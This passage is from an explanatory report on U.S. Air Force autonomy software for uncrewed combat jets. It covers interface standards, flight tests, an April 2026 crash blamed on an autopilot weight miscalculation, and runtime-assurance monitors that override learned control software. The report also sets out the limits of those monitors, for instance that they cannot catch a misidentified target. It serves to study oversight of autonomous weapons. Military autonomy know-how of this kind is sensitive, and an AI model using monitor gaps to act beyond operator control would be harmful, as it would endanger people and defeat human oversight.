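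This freedom has made UCI easier to adopt but has also produced dialects. Liu and Noble acknowledge that UCI "lacks a common implementation", so programmes write their own extensions and then need translators to exchange messages. With five dialects, ten different pairs might need a translator. The Air Force intends to fix this with UCI 3.0, which will have a core set of messages for everyone and separate sets for particular missions.

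Open Mission Systems (OMS) works at a lower level, between the sensors, computers and programs that make up an aircraft's mission equipment. It divides them into replaceable units and standardises how those units exchange data. The U.S. Air Force has since absorbed OMS into a larger architecture for mission equipment, according to its *Agile Mission Suite Government Reference Architecture (AMS GRA)*.

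The U.S. Air Force's *OAM Brochure* says that OMS enables "Plug and Talk" but does not guarantee "Plug and Play", so systems engineers still have work to do. In its example, engineers add target-recognition software to an aircraft that already complies with OMS. They recompile the program with the aircraft's own communication library, install it, and then adjust the operator's display and the health-monitoring software to handle its output. The sensors and the vehicle management system need no changes.

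OMS also lets a company keep the inner workings of its product secret, as long as it documents the external interfaces and the computing resources the product needs. Companies would be reluctant to take part otherwise. But this secrecy makes faults harder to diagnose. If a jet turns two seconds late and neither company can read the other's code, their engineers have to work out the cause from the messages between their products.

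### How an order travels

Suppose an F-22 pilot orders an FQ-44 to patrol an area of sea. In simplified form, the pilot draws a box around the area on a display and selects "patrol". The display's software turns this into a message containing the corners of the box, the permitted heights, the start and end times, and a number that identifies the order. The Navy tested a similar order in December 2025, when a virtual F/A-18 directed two real BQM-177As to defend patrol locations against simulated aircraft.

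When the message reaches the jet, software checks that it is complete and that the sender has authority over the aircraft, then returns an acknowledgement. The pilot then knows only that the order arrived. Mission autonomy still has to check whether the jet has enough fuel and whether the box overlaps any closed airspace before it accepts or rejects the order. If the acknowledgement gets lost and the pilot sends the order again, the number identifies it as a repeat rather than an order for a second patrol.

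Mission autonomy then plans an oval track inside the box and passes it to flight autonomy as a series of commands. Flight autonomy's regular reports have to show when it can't fly a command as given. Otherwise mission autonomy will keep planning as if the aircraft were making a turn that it isn't.

Mission autonomy condenses this stream of reports into a few status messages for the pilot, such as "on the way", "patrolling" or "leaving, low fuel". Frequent updates keep the display current, but they use scarce radio capacity, and each transmission may help an enemy find the jet. Liu and Noble write that the Air Force wants to streamline over-the-air messaging, including acknowledgements, authorisations and the frequency of status reports.

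Programs that exchange standard messages can work together even if different companies wrote them. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *OpenUxAS*, public software for coordinating several drones, uses a similar design. Each service subscribes to the kinds of message it needs and responds to requests. An engineer can replace one route planner with another that reads and writes the same messages.

### What the interface leaves to engineers

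The new planner will receive the same kinds of messages, but their content depends on the aircraft. In the OMS example, a radar produces images and tracks of moving objects, while an infrared sensor produces lines of bearing, which give a target's direction but not its distance. Both sensors follow the standard. Many fields in UCI messages are also optional, so two valid reports of the same enemy aircraft may contain different amounts of information. Software that ranks threats by distance will do badly on a jet that often can't measure distance.

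Mission autonomy's model of the aircraft's performance also has to match the new jet. The radius of a level turn is

$$r=\frac{v^2}{g\sqrt{n^2-1}}$$

where *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *n* is the load factor, the lift on the aircraft divided by its weight. Take two imaginary jets, both flying at 250 metres per second. One can sustain a load factor of 4, which gives a radius of about 1.6 kilometres and a half-circle that takes 21 seconds. The other can sustain only 3, so its radius is about 2.3 kilometres and the same half-circle takes 28 seconds.

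If the software has the first jet's figures but flies the second, each half-circle takes about seven seconds longer than planned and ends more than a kilometre wide of the planned position. Flight autonomy keeps the turn safe, but if two jets are timing their turns so that one radar always points north, the coverage will have a gap. A standard message can carry the correct figure, but someone still has to measure it for different heights, fuel loads and weapons.

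Timing causes a similar problem. A jet turning at 10 degrees a second swings its nose two degrees in a fifth of a second, and two degrees was the full width of the gun cone in the AlphaDogfight Trials. If messages take a fifth of a second longer to pass through a new aircraft's computers, a well-aimed shot can miss even though every message is correct. The Air Force is still studying timing in another of its architectures, the one for weapons. Liu and Noble's plans for its next release include testing delays during specific manoeuvres.

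A common computing standard may let the same program run on different processors, but it doesn't make them equally fast. A planner that considers 1,000 routes in the time available on one computer may manage only 500 on another and choose a worse route. Learned software can also behave differently because of tiny rounding differences between processors. Lockheed Martin's AlphaDogfight team found that such differences between graphics processors sometimes changed who won a fight.

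A neural network that moves the stick and throttle directly learns how one airframe behaves, including how fast it rolls and how quickly its engine responds. A-GRA avoids much of this dependence on the airframe by leaving the control surfaces to flight autonomy. A network that only chooses headings and speeds should be easier to move to another aircraft, but it may still have learned tactics that don't suit that aircraft. For example, the last moment at which a jet can turn and outrun a missile depends on how fast the jet turns and accelerates, so an agent that learned this timing on a more agile jet would turn away too late on a less agile one.

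The vendor can put the new aircraft into the simulator and train the software again. This might take hours or weeks, judging by the training times in the previous section. The simulation of the new aircraft must also be accurate, which depends on data that the aircraft maker holds.

Replacing the operator's display is technically easier, and A-GRA should eventually let one display control several kinds of uncrewed aircraft. People take longer to adapt to new software. If it reports contacts in a different order or breaks off an attack earlier, the F-22 pilot has to learn what to expect from it. Brigadier General David Epperson, who commands the Air Force's Warfare Center, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the service would have to learn how changes in mission autonomy affect the pilot in charge and their training.

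### How portable is the software?

The U.S. Air Force claims in *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* that autonomy software can move between platforms "in hours rather than months". The closest public measurement is for replacing an operator interface, which is easier because the interface, unlike autonomy software, doesn't have to account for how tightly a jet can turn. In *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*, Taylor (2025) reported Colonel John Dayton's statement that this replacement used to take four months and now takes under five hours. Dayton also said the architecture was "proving itself out in the lab".

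In February 2026 a YFQ-44A switched mid-flight from Hivemind to Anduril's Lattice (*Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Two programs can therefore share an aircraft, but both were already aboard, so the flight doesn't show how long either took to install. Only Hivemind was another company's software, since Anduril also built the jet.

Companies give longer estimates for integrating software with a new aircraft. Ben Bradley of Shield AI said it takes weeks and that the company was getting faster with each new aircraft. Anduril's Jason Levin said in mid-February that his company had worked closely with Shield AI "for the last several months", according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026). After the flight, Anduril called the integration "a significant technical endeavor" that had gone quickly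 because both sides adopted A-GRA early, according to ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software* (2026). Bradley may have meant the time needed to connect the software, while Levin may have included the time needed to prepare it for flight.

The Navy's BQM-177A project took 16 months. Before the patrol mission in December 2025, Shield AI and the Navy had to validate the drone's control laws and basic autonomous behaviours, which they did in August. Integrating a CCA should be quicker because its maker has to supply compliant flight autonomy with the jet. The Navy's schedule is a better guide to adding aircraft from outside the programme.

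Writing software that meets a specification can also be slow. Liu and Noble give test results for five companies building to the same specification for an airborne communications system. With only the first of three sets of parameters in use, four of the companies had passed between 9 and 13 of 14 tests. The fifth claimed to have passed all 14, but a laboratory was still checking that claim. The products were unfinished, and conformance tests are meant to find such faults early.

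Weapons offer better evidence of what a common interface can save. By Liu and Noble's figures, adding a new weapon to an aircraft takes about 7.5 years without the Universal Armament Interface and about 1.5 years with it, and the interface saves about $22 million. A new autonomy program should be faster to add than a new missile, because it doesn't have to separate cleanly from a wing at high speed. Still, the weapons interface is mature and cut the time by 80%, not to zero. A-GRA seems much more likely to remove most, but not all, of the work than to make integration generally a matter of hours.

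Some companies doubt that autonomy software should be separated from the aircraft. Skydio, which makes small drones, designs the two as one product so that it can optimise perception, planning and control together, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Autonomy Stack*. Collins Aerospace argues in the same article that a company can invest in one autonomy core and use it on many aircraft. Both arguments can be right, because software tuned to one drone may fly it better, while an air force with several kinds of aircraft may accept some lost performance so that it can change supplier.

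Lieutenant Colonel Jensen told Air & Space Forces Magazine that A-GRA sets a baseline, but that the competing software systems are neither the same nor completely equal. Colonel Helfrich says A-GRA makes problems quick to fix. He expects the first version to be a "minimum viable product", which vendors will improve as operators find its weaknesses. This approach is sensible if the weaknesses show up in training, but a mismatch that only makes the tactics slightly worse could go unnoticed for a long time, because flight autonomy will keep the jet flying safely.

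Officials are less consistent about how software updates affect airworthiness. In the July announcement, they promised updates to mission software "without impacting airworthiness". A month earlier, Liu and Noble had promised only "reduced airworthiness impacts" from A-GRA, which is easier to believe. New tactics could, for instance, involve more hard turns and so wear the airframe more, even if flight autonomy keeps every turn within limits.

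A-GRA is also unfinished. Liu and Noble's priorities for the next phase include unspecified "high-priority gaps" and bringing the reference implementation up to version 6.0. Reliable Robotics is helping make A-GRA compatible with commercial systems for avoiding other aircraft and working with air traffic control, according to Defense and Munitions.

Outsiders can check only part of the Air Force's case. Anyone can read the standards cleared for public release, but people outside the defence department must apply for an account to see more, according to the Defense Standardization Program's *Modular System Interface (MSI) Repositories*. The standard for ground systems, which covers mission planning, was unavailable when the U.S. Air Force posted *Terrestrial Government Reference Architecture (T-GRA)*, and Liu and Noble were still planning its release in June 2026. The detailed performance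 models of the FQ-42 and FQ-44 are not public either. Collins called its work on the YFQ-42A a "rapid integration" but did not say how long it took.

The most useful missing evidence is a comparison of how one vendor's software performs the same tasks on both CCA models. Shield AI's software must be able to fly both in simulation, but as of March 2026 the Air Force had paired it only with Anduril's jet for flight tests.

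## What have flight tests shown so far?

Software trained by machine learning first flew a real fighter jet in December 2022, and the vendors' mission autonomy first flew the CCA prototypes in February 2026. The tests are good evidence that such software can control a jet and carry out orders, but weak evidence of how well it would perform in combat, because most of the opponents were simulated and the organisers have published almost no scores.

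Nearly every account of the flight tests comes from the Air Force, DARPA or a company that sells the aircraft or the software. The flights they announce almost certainly happened, but they choose what to announce, and they usually give no numbers to support phrases such as "high accuracy".

### Learned agents in the X-62A

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. It can imitate the handling of other aircraft, so its flight controls were already suited to experiments. In early December 2022, developers in DARPA's ACE programme loaded their AI agents into it, and the agents flew it over several days with a safety pilot aboard. Less than three years earlier, ACE's agents had flown only simulated F-16s, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

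The AI agents that flew the X-62 VISTA came from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, according to The Aviationist's *Artificial Intelligence Successfully Piloted The X-62 VISTA* (2023). The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) tested its own agents on the aircraft in the same month. AFRL counts 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, and FlightGlobal reports that the software controlled the aircraft for more than 17 hours, or almost an hour and a half per flight.

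Some of the agents fought one opponent beyond visual range, and others flew dogfights. All the opponents and weapons were simulated. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said the team varied the starting conditions and the adversaries. This variation matters because an agent may do well only from positions it has practised.

Simulated opponents are a sensible place to start because an agent that misjudges a pass can't collide with them. For the same reason, these flights couldn't show how an agent would behave near a real, crewed aircraft.

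The Test Pilot School took that step in September 2023, when the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the agent began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to attacks, and that the two jets finally flew nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined speed, they were little more than a second apart.

The X-62A carried two pilots for safety. The Washington Times (2024) points out that nobody had yet trained Falco, the winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials, to follow the rules that protect pilots. Flying head-on towards a real F-16 therefore tested learned software in a new way, even if the agent had already mastered the manoeuvres in simulation.

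Neither DARPA nor the Air Force Research Laboratory would tell the newspaper who won. Hefron told reporters the purpose was to find a safe way to test AI agents in air combat (Defense One, 2024). That's a reasonable aim for a first test, but it leaves open whether the agents fought as well in the air as Falco had in a simulator.

The X-62A flights support the conclusion that a team can safely test "non-deterministic" AI, which can respond differently to the same situation, if two pilots are ready to take over and the team builds up carefully from easy manoeuvres to hard ones. Edwards Air Force Base goes further, claiming that the X-62A proved it is possible to use such AI safely in aerospace. That claim is broader than the flights support, because an uncrewed aircraft has no pilots to fall back on.

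The ACE flights provide little evidence about how reliable any one version of the software was. ACE made 21 flights in three separate periods between December 2022 and September 2023, testing many versions of several developers' software. Engineers reprogrammed the agents nearly every day and changed more than 100,000 lines of code, according to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. Such fast changes are useful in research, and making them safely was an achievement.

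One of these developers was a team from the Air Force and MIT, which joined ACE in 2022 and within six months had trained and flown a "liquid time-constant network." Its neurons react faster or slower depending on their inputs, which suits inputs that change continuously, like those in flight. Search, who describes this work, also notes that the X-62A leaves out real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries, and any mission other than air-to-air combat. Because there were no real sensors to fool, the crewed F-16 couldn't hide from the agents, though it could still surprise them with a turn.

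Search expected the lessons of ACE to feed into another Air Force project, the Viper Experimental Next-Gen Operations Model, or VENOM. VENOM installs autonomy software on several F-16s, which pilots call Vipers. A pilot stays aboard to start and stop the software, as on the X-62A.

Crewed test aircraft let engineers fly unproven software early, because a pilot can switch it off and land. With more than one aircraft, engineers can also test teamwork, which the X-62A can't do alone. But crewed aircraft are imperfect stand-ins for a CCA, because the software has to keep the forces bearable for the pilot, and tactics that suit an F-16 may not suit an FQ-44.

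### Several vendors' software on one uncrewed jet

Shield AI's Hivemind software flew General Atomics' uncrewed MQ-20 Avenger at least twice in 2025. General Atomics has had the jet since 2008 and often uses it as a substitute for a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA). According to The Aviationist, the February flight mainly checked that Hivemind worked with the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) interfaces, and in June the jet scored its first simulated air-to-air kill.

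In a simulated kill, a computer calculates that a missile would have hit. The result is only as accurate as the computer's model of the missile, and it also depends on what the target was doing. A target that flies straight is easy to hit, so an air force would want to see results against one that turns away early, jams the radar and fires back.

General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) describes a company-funded 2025 flight in which the uncrewed MQ-20 jet switched in the air between the company's TacACE software and another company's Hivemind. This was before anyone tried using two companies' software on a CCA. Pilots in F-22s also directed the MQ-20 in November 2025 and February 2026.

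These flights were a cheap way to find faults in the interfaces and the software, but they can't show how the same software would fly a YFQ-42A. General Atomics already knew the Avenger very well, which probably made the integration easier than it would be on a new jet.

Hivemind also flew the two BQM-177A target drones in the Navy's patrol test of December 2025, which Shield AI (2026) calls "live-virtual-constructive". The drones were real (live), the F/A-18 was a simulator with a person in it (virtual), and the enemies were simulated and flown by a computer (constructive).

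Mixing the three kinds lets a test include a large enemy force without the cost of a real one or the danger of a collision. But the computer usually sends the drones the positions of the constructive enemies, since a real radar has nothing to detect. A team can learn a lot from these tests about how software divides up targets and keeps its aircraft apart, but almost nothing about how it handles a faint or misleading radar return.

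### The first CCA flights under mission autonomy

The CCA prototypes flew with their makers' own flight autonomy for several months before mission autonomy took control. It first controlled the YFQ-42A in February 2026, during a four-hour flight with Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software. An operator switched on the autonomy mode from a ground console, and General Atomics says the jet carried out the commands that followed "with high accuracy".

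Four hours is a long first flight for new software, which suggests that the connection between Sidekick and the jet was stable. However, the operator decided what the jet should do next, so the flight tested whether the software could carry out commands more than whether it could make good decisions. General Atomics does not describe an opponent or give any measure of accuracy, such as how far the jet strayed from its intended path.

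The timing of Shield AI's first flight on the other prototype, the YFQ-44A, is less clear. On 12 February the Air Force announced that both software vendors had begun flight testing. But a Shield AI statement the next day, carried by ASDNews as *Shield AI Selected as Mission Autonomy Provider for the USAF CCA Program* (2026), said Hivemind was integrated with the aircraft and in system-level testing, with flights expected "in the coming months". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Anduril expected one "very soon".

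On 26 February, Shield AI announced Hivemind's first flight on a CCA, over the Mojave Desert, in *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026). The announcement doesn't give the date of the flight, but it took place between 13 and 26 February if both of the company's statements are accurate. The Air Force was therefore right about Collins but slightly early about Shield AI, unless it was counting Hivemind's flights on other aircraft such as the MQ-20.

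Before the flight, engineers from Anduril and Shield AI tested the combined system in two ways. Software-in-the-loop tests run the programs in a simulated aircraft on ordinary computers. Hardware-in-the-loop tests run them on the jet's own computers in a simulated flight, which can reveal problems such as a processor that is too slow.

The YFQ-44A took off and flew to a set point, where Hivemind took over and worked through a series of test cards, the written instructions for each task. The jet then switched to Anduril's Lattice, which repeated the tasks before the jet landed. Anduril could evidently take control from either program in flight. Shield AI describes the tasks as "mid-mission updates and initial operational behaviors", so Hivemind had to respond to new orders as well as follow a plan.

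Having two programs do the same tasks on one aircraft, an hour or so apart at most, is close to an ideal comparison. The weather was nearly the same, and the main difference was that the jet had less fuel, and so was lighter, by the time Lattice took over. A buyer could learn from such a flight which program held its position better or reacted faster to a change of orders. Anduril's account, which ASDNews published, gives no comparative scores and reports only that both programs completed the tasks and that Hivemind "performed as expected".

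### The crash of April 2026

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff from General Atomics' airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics paused flights of the type and continued ground tests while it investigated the crash with the Air Force. It resumed flights on 20 May, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap*. Four weeks later, the Air Force ordered the type into production.

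General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the jet's crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity." The company changed the software, and technical authorities approved the change before flights resumed.

An autopilot needs both figures, most of all at take-off, because a jet has little speed or height to spare shortly afterwards. The minimum speed at which the wings can carry the jet rises with the square root of its weight, so a jet 10% heavier than its software assumes needs about 5% more speed.

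The centre of gravity, the point where the jet would balance, affects how its nose moves. Suppose a gust lifts the nose a little and the jet gains some extra lift, Δ*L*. That lift acts at a place called the neutral point, and its turning effect on the nose is

$$\Delta M=-\Delta L\,(x_n-x_g)$$

where *x*ₙ is the distance from the nose to the neutral point and *x*g is the distance from the nose to the centre of gravity. A negative Δ*M* pushes the nose back down. In an imaginary jet, the centre of gravity should be 10 centimetres ahead of the neutral point. If it is really five centimetres further back than that, the jet corrects itself only half as strongly. If it is 15 centimetres further back, the effect reverses, and the gust pushes the nose higher still. Software can fly an unstable jet, and F-16s have depended on this since the 1970s, but the software has to make corrections of the right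 size.

General Atomics hasn't said which way the error went or how large it was. Nor has it said whether the autopilot miscalculated or received bad data, for example about how much fuel was aboard. A programming mistake needs new code, while bad data also calls for a better check on the information that people or sensors supply. The calculation will become harder in service, because the jet's weight and centre of gravity shift as it burns fuel and releases missiles.

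This cause suggests a fault in flight autonomy, because weight and balance are specific to an airframe. The YFQ-42A can also take off without mission autonomy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* stresses that the autopilot is separate from the software that Collins and Shield AI are developing. Sidekick might have been aboard, but it would normally direct where the jet goes and leave balance calculations to the autopilot.

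*AI-Enabled Combat Drone Crashes During Test in California*, an entry in the OECD's incident database, nevertheless attributes the crash to "a malfunction of the AI system or its integration". This text is labeled as AI-generated, and the OECD adds that entries don't represent its official views. The entry describes the investigation as under way, so it was probably generated from news reports published before General Atomics gave a cause.

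Nothing in the public explanation suggests that a program made a bad decision, which is what most people would imagine if they read that an "AI-enabled combat drone" had malfunctioned. A very broad definition of AI might include an autopilot, but anyone who uses such databases to compare the safety of different AI systems should leave this crash out of the record for mission autonomy.

The only CCA crash with a published cause involved a failure of flight autonomy, the software the Air Force relies on to keep the jet safe while vendors change the tactics. The failure counts against dividing the software this way, but it doesn't make the division a mistake, since a single large program could have contained the same error and would have been harder to fix. The crash does show that flight autonomy needs as much scrutiny as the "AI pilot," which gets most of the attention.

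Colonel Helfrich said the crash justified the Air Force's approach of accepting risk in testing to reduce it in operations. There is a good argument for this, since losing an uncrewed prototype costs money, while the same fault in a deployed fleet could ground every aircraft during a war. Helfrich also said "we pushed the envelope", which is harder to reconcile with the published cause. Correct weight and balance is one of the most basic requirements for any flight, though the jet may have been carrying an unusual load that day.

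A pilot on board might have felt the jet respond wrongly and taken over, as the pilots in the X-62A were there to do. A ground operator can't feel the aircraft move and learns of a wrong response later. Because the jet had just taken off, there may have been no time to intervene.

### Ordinary crews and larger formations

The other CCA prototype, the YFQ-44A, kept flying. The Experimental Operations Unit flew one on several sorties from Edwards in the week of the crash. The purpose of the exercise was to have the unit's airmen run the flights instead of engineers or test pilots. Air Force Materiel Command announced on 16 April that the exercise had ended and called it "critical".

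The unit was working on how to deploy a CCA and keep it flying from bases an enemy could attack. The useful measures in such an exercise are how many people and how much equipment each jet needs, and how soon it can fly again after landing. A cheap aircraft would lose much of its advantage if it needed many specialists on the ground. The exercise tested the people and their procedures more than the tactics software, so the successful sorties mainly show that the CCA no longer depends entirely on its makers' staff.

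Later flights that year came closer to combat. Each prototype fired a missile at a digital target, the YFQ-44A in July and the YFQ-42A in November. In October, an F-22 pilot directed an FQ-44 in flight, Stassis reported.

On 26 October, Hivemind flew several CCAs in formation, according to *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026). *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that the aircraft also carried out tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range. Both articles called this a first for CCAs. Hivemind had first flown a single YFQ-44A eight months earlier.

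This flight is the most relevant so far to the job the Air Force is buying CCAs to do. Flying in formation requires each jet to predict where the others will be, and long-range tactics require them to divide up the work. However, the account comes from Shield AI. Carrying out a tactic also doesn't guarantee a win, since a pair of jets can split up and attack from two sides as planned and still lose to an enemy who expected it.

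### Emerald Flag

In early December 2026 the Air Force sent CCAs to their first large exercise with other combat aircraft. Two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida, according to *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). Amateurs followed them on flight-tracking websites, making this one of the few CCA flights that outsiders have been able to check.

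The journey was itself a test, because the two bases are about 1,785 miles apart and neither aircraft can refuel in the air. The Air Force also had to arrange clearances with the Federal Aviation Administration, which restricts where uncrewed aircraft may fly, and crewed aircraft probably went along to keep watch. All four jets arrived, which is some evidence of their range and mechanical reliability but very little evidence of mission autonomy, because a long flight between two friendly bases needs no tactics.

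The 96th Test Wing at Eglin Air Force Base, near Tyndall, has run the exercise, Emerald Flag, since 2020. It focuses on the networks that connect aircraft and commanders. This year the CCAs were to join older and newer crewed fighters in an offensive against enemy aircraft. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the Experimental Operations Unit's director of operations, said in September that this would be the first live demonstration of the whole chain of steps in a CCA mission.

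Bartlett said of the scale, "It'll be small," and expected to learn as much about trust as about technology. His technical questions included whether the radio works and whether the button a pilot presses to say "target" works. The X-62A tests, which included a dogfight at 1,200 miles per hour, didn't need to settle these questions because pilots were aboard. They matter for a CCA because, however well it flies, it is of little use if its pilot can't reliably designate a target.

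The Air Force had released no results by early December. A spokesperson said the service would "provide limited details" after the event and would not comment beforehand on its test plans or the outcomes it wanted, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). If the Air Force later calls Emerald Flag a success, outsiders will have no stated goals to check that claim against, though secrecy about tactics is understandable because a future enemy would study them.

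## How can the software be shown safe before it is armed and after each update?

Engineers usually divide this question into verification and validation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) defines verification as checking that a system meets its requirements, and validation as checking that it meets its users' needs. For example, a jet that never breaks its height limit could pass verification but fail validation because it loses every fight.

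Before the Air Force arms a CCA, it needs to know that the jet will avoid the ground and the F-22 beside it, and will attack only what the pilot selected. A simple program can prevent the jet from hitting the ground by taking control when necessary, but no such program can reliably stop it from mistaking one aircraft for another. Evidence that the jet identifies aircraft correctly therefore has to come mostly from tests.

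### Why nobody can test every situation

Suppose 12 numbers describe a fight between two jets, such as their positions, speeds and angles, and engineers want to test 20 values of each. That makes 20¹² situations, or about four million billion. A simulator that checked a million every second would take about 130 years to check them all. Each extra missile or aircraft multiplies the total.

Conventional software has too many possible inputs to test them all, but engineers can read the code and see which inputs it treats alike. If the code sends a jet home when fuel falls below 500 kilograms, tests at 499 and 501 kilograms cover most of what could go wrong. A neural network has no such rule to read, so its behaviour might change at any input. Planning software has readable code, but a tiny change in the input can make it switch to a completely different route.

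The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It warns that training on the same data twice can produce different models, and it requires some test data that the developers never see, including situations unlike those in training. But the December 2024 version excludes reinforcement learning, the method used to train the winner of the AlphaDogfight Trials more than four years earlier, until test procedures for it "mature".

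Most tests have to run in a simulator, which never matches the jet exactly. If the real engine responds half a second later than the simulated one, a jet flying at 250 metres per second will travel 125 metres further before it starts to accelerate than it did in the simulator.

Opponents also adapt. A weakness that appears in one of every 1,000 random fights looks minor in a test report, but an enemy who discovers it may be able to trigger it every time, as Banger tried to do in the AlphaDogfight final. Testers can train another agent to search for weaknesses, but it will find only those its own training leads it to.

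### How runtime assurance works

Runtime assurance adds a simpler program alongside the complex software. The simpler program checks the jet's state throughout the flight and takes over if the jet is about to break a safety limit, so engineers don't have to predict everything the complex software might do.

The best-known example, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), protects human pilots. Hobbs and colleagues recount a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g. The jet dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor, in another aircraft, called three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the jet upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

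The monitor in Auto GCAS repeatedly calculates the path the jet would take if it began to recover at that moment, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety buffer. When the path touches the buffer, a backup controller takes over from the pilot and flies one fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull. Once the jet is on course to clear the ground, the system returns control to the pilot.

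*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) treats the human here as the "black box" and the monitor as the part engineers can inspect. On a CCA, mission autonomy would take the human's place. The monitor would work the same way, because it depends on where the jet is and what it can do, not on the reason for a dive command.

A fixed minimum height would be a poor substitute, because the room a jet needs depends on its speed and dive angle. If the speed stays constant and the pull starts at full strength, the height lost in the pull is

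$$\Delta h=\frac{v^2}{g}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}\right)$$

where *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, γ is the dive angle and *n* is the load factor. At 250 metres per second in a 45-degree dive, a pull with a load factor of 5 takes about 450 metres. Rolling upright beforehand costs nearly 180 metres for each second it lasts.

If the jet can manage a load factor of only 4, perhaps because it is heavier than the software assumes, the pull takes about 590 metres. A monitor that assumes 5 will then act about 140 metres too late. This kind of error is plausible, since the autopilot of the YFQ-42A that crashed in April 2026 had miscalculated the aircraft's weight.

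Acting too early also causes trouble. The designers of Auto GCAS put "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started to recover when they became uncomfortable. Engineers concluded from the results that pilots would accept an automatic recovery that began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

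The monitor on an uncrewed jet could act earlier because its interventions would not disturb a pilot. But a jet flying low to hide from radar would then climb into view more often than it needed to.

Auto GCAS takes over abruptly. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler system, Guardrails, which mixes the pilot's command with the backup controller's:

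$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{backup}},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta h}$$

Here *h* is the remaining safety margin and β sets how sharply the system responds. λ is close to 0 far from a limit, where the pilot has control, and rises to 1 at the limit, where the backup has control. If λ is 0.25 at some margin, it will be 0.5 at half that margin.

The team tested Guardrails on the X-62A over five flights in September 2024. The pilot tried to break through a floor at 18,700 feet, a ceiling at 22,700 feet and an invisible fence. Guardrails kept the jet inside these limits in all 14 tests, but the jet exceeded its load limit by fractions of a g because its controls respond in a more complicated way than the simple model in the software.

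A pilot who tries to break the rules is a good but imperfect stand-in for faulty software, because a learned agent might reverse its commands many times a second, which no human can do. Singletary also runs a company that is turning this research into products. The team left avoiding other aircraft for future work, and a CCA needs that ability before it can safely fly close to an F-22.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines an aircraft with three layers of monitoring over a neural network. One program limits quantities such as speed and angle of attack, a second guards against collisions and entry into closed airspace, and a human safety pilot backs up the second program. A CCA would not have the safety pilot.

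### What a monitor cannot guard

Runtime assurance works well when engineers can define the limit using quantities the jet can measure and know a manoeuvre that keeps the jet safe. Height, load and airspace boundaries meet these conditions, but separation from other aircraft meets them less well. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman that must stay at least 30 metres from its leader. That rule is easy to write down, but the monitor needs an accurate position for the leader, and the best escape manoeuvre depends on where the leader turns.

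A wrong target identification is much harder to catch. To notice that the software has labelled an airliner as a bomber, the monitor would have to identify the aircraft correctly, which is the task the software got wrong. The monitor can still check that a pilot designated the target and that the target is inside the permitted area, but the airliner could pass both checks if the pilot accepted the wrong label.

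As a backup, engineers could block any shot when the software's confidence is low. But that confidence usually comes from the same software that may have made the mistake. Holding fire isn't always safe either, since the target may be about to shoot at the F-22.

Hobbs and colleagues call runtime assurance "not a panacea". It adds cost and parts that can fail, and it gives hackers another way to attack the system. They also want engineers to have some confidence in the main software before adding a monitor.

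### What a clean test record proves

For the failures that a monitor can't prevent, testers have to estimate how often they happen. If the software fails on a fraction *p* of sorties, the chance of flying *n* independent sorties without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

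If the software flies n sorties without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Sixty clean sorties therefore can't rule out a failure rate of 5%. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean sorties, or almost six years at ten a week. One failure along the way raises the total needed to about 4,700.

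If the Air Force has 150 aircraft and each flies 100 sorties a year, a 5% failure rate means 750 failures a year, while a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 15. Even 15 failures a year would be disastrous if they were attacks on the wrong aircraft, though they would hardly matter if they were badly flown turns.

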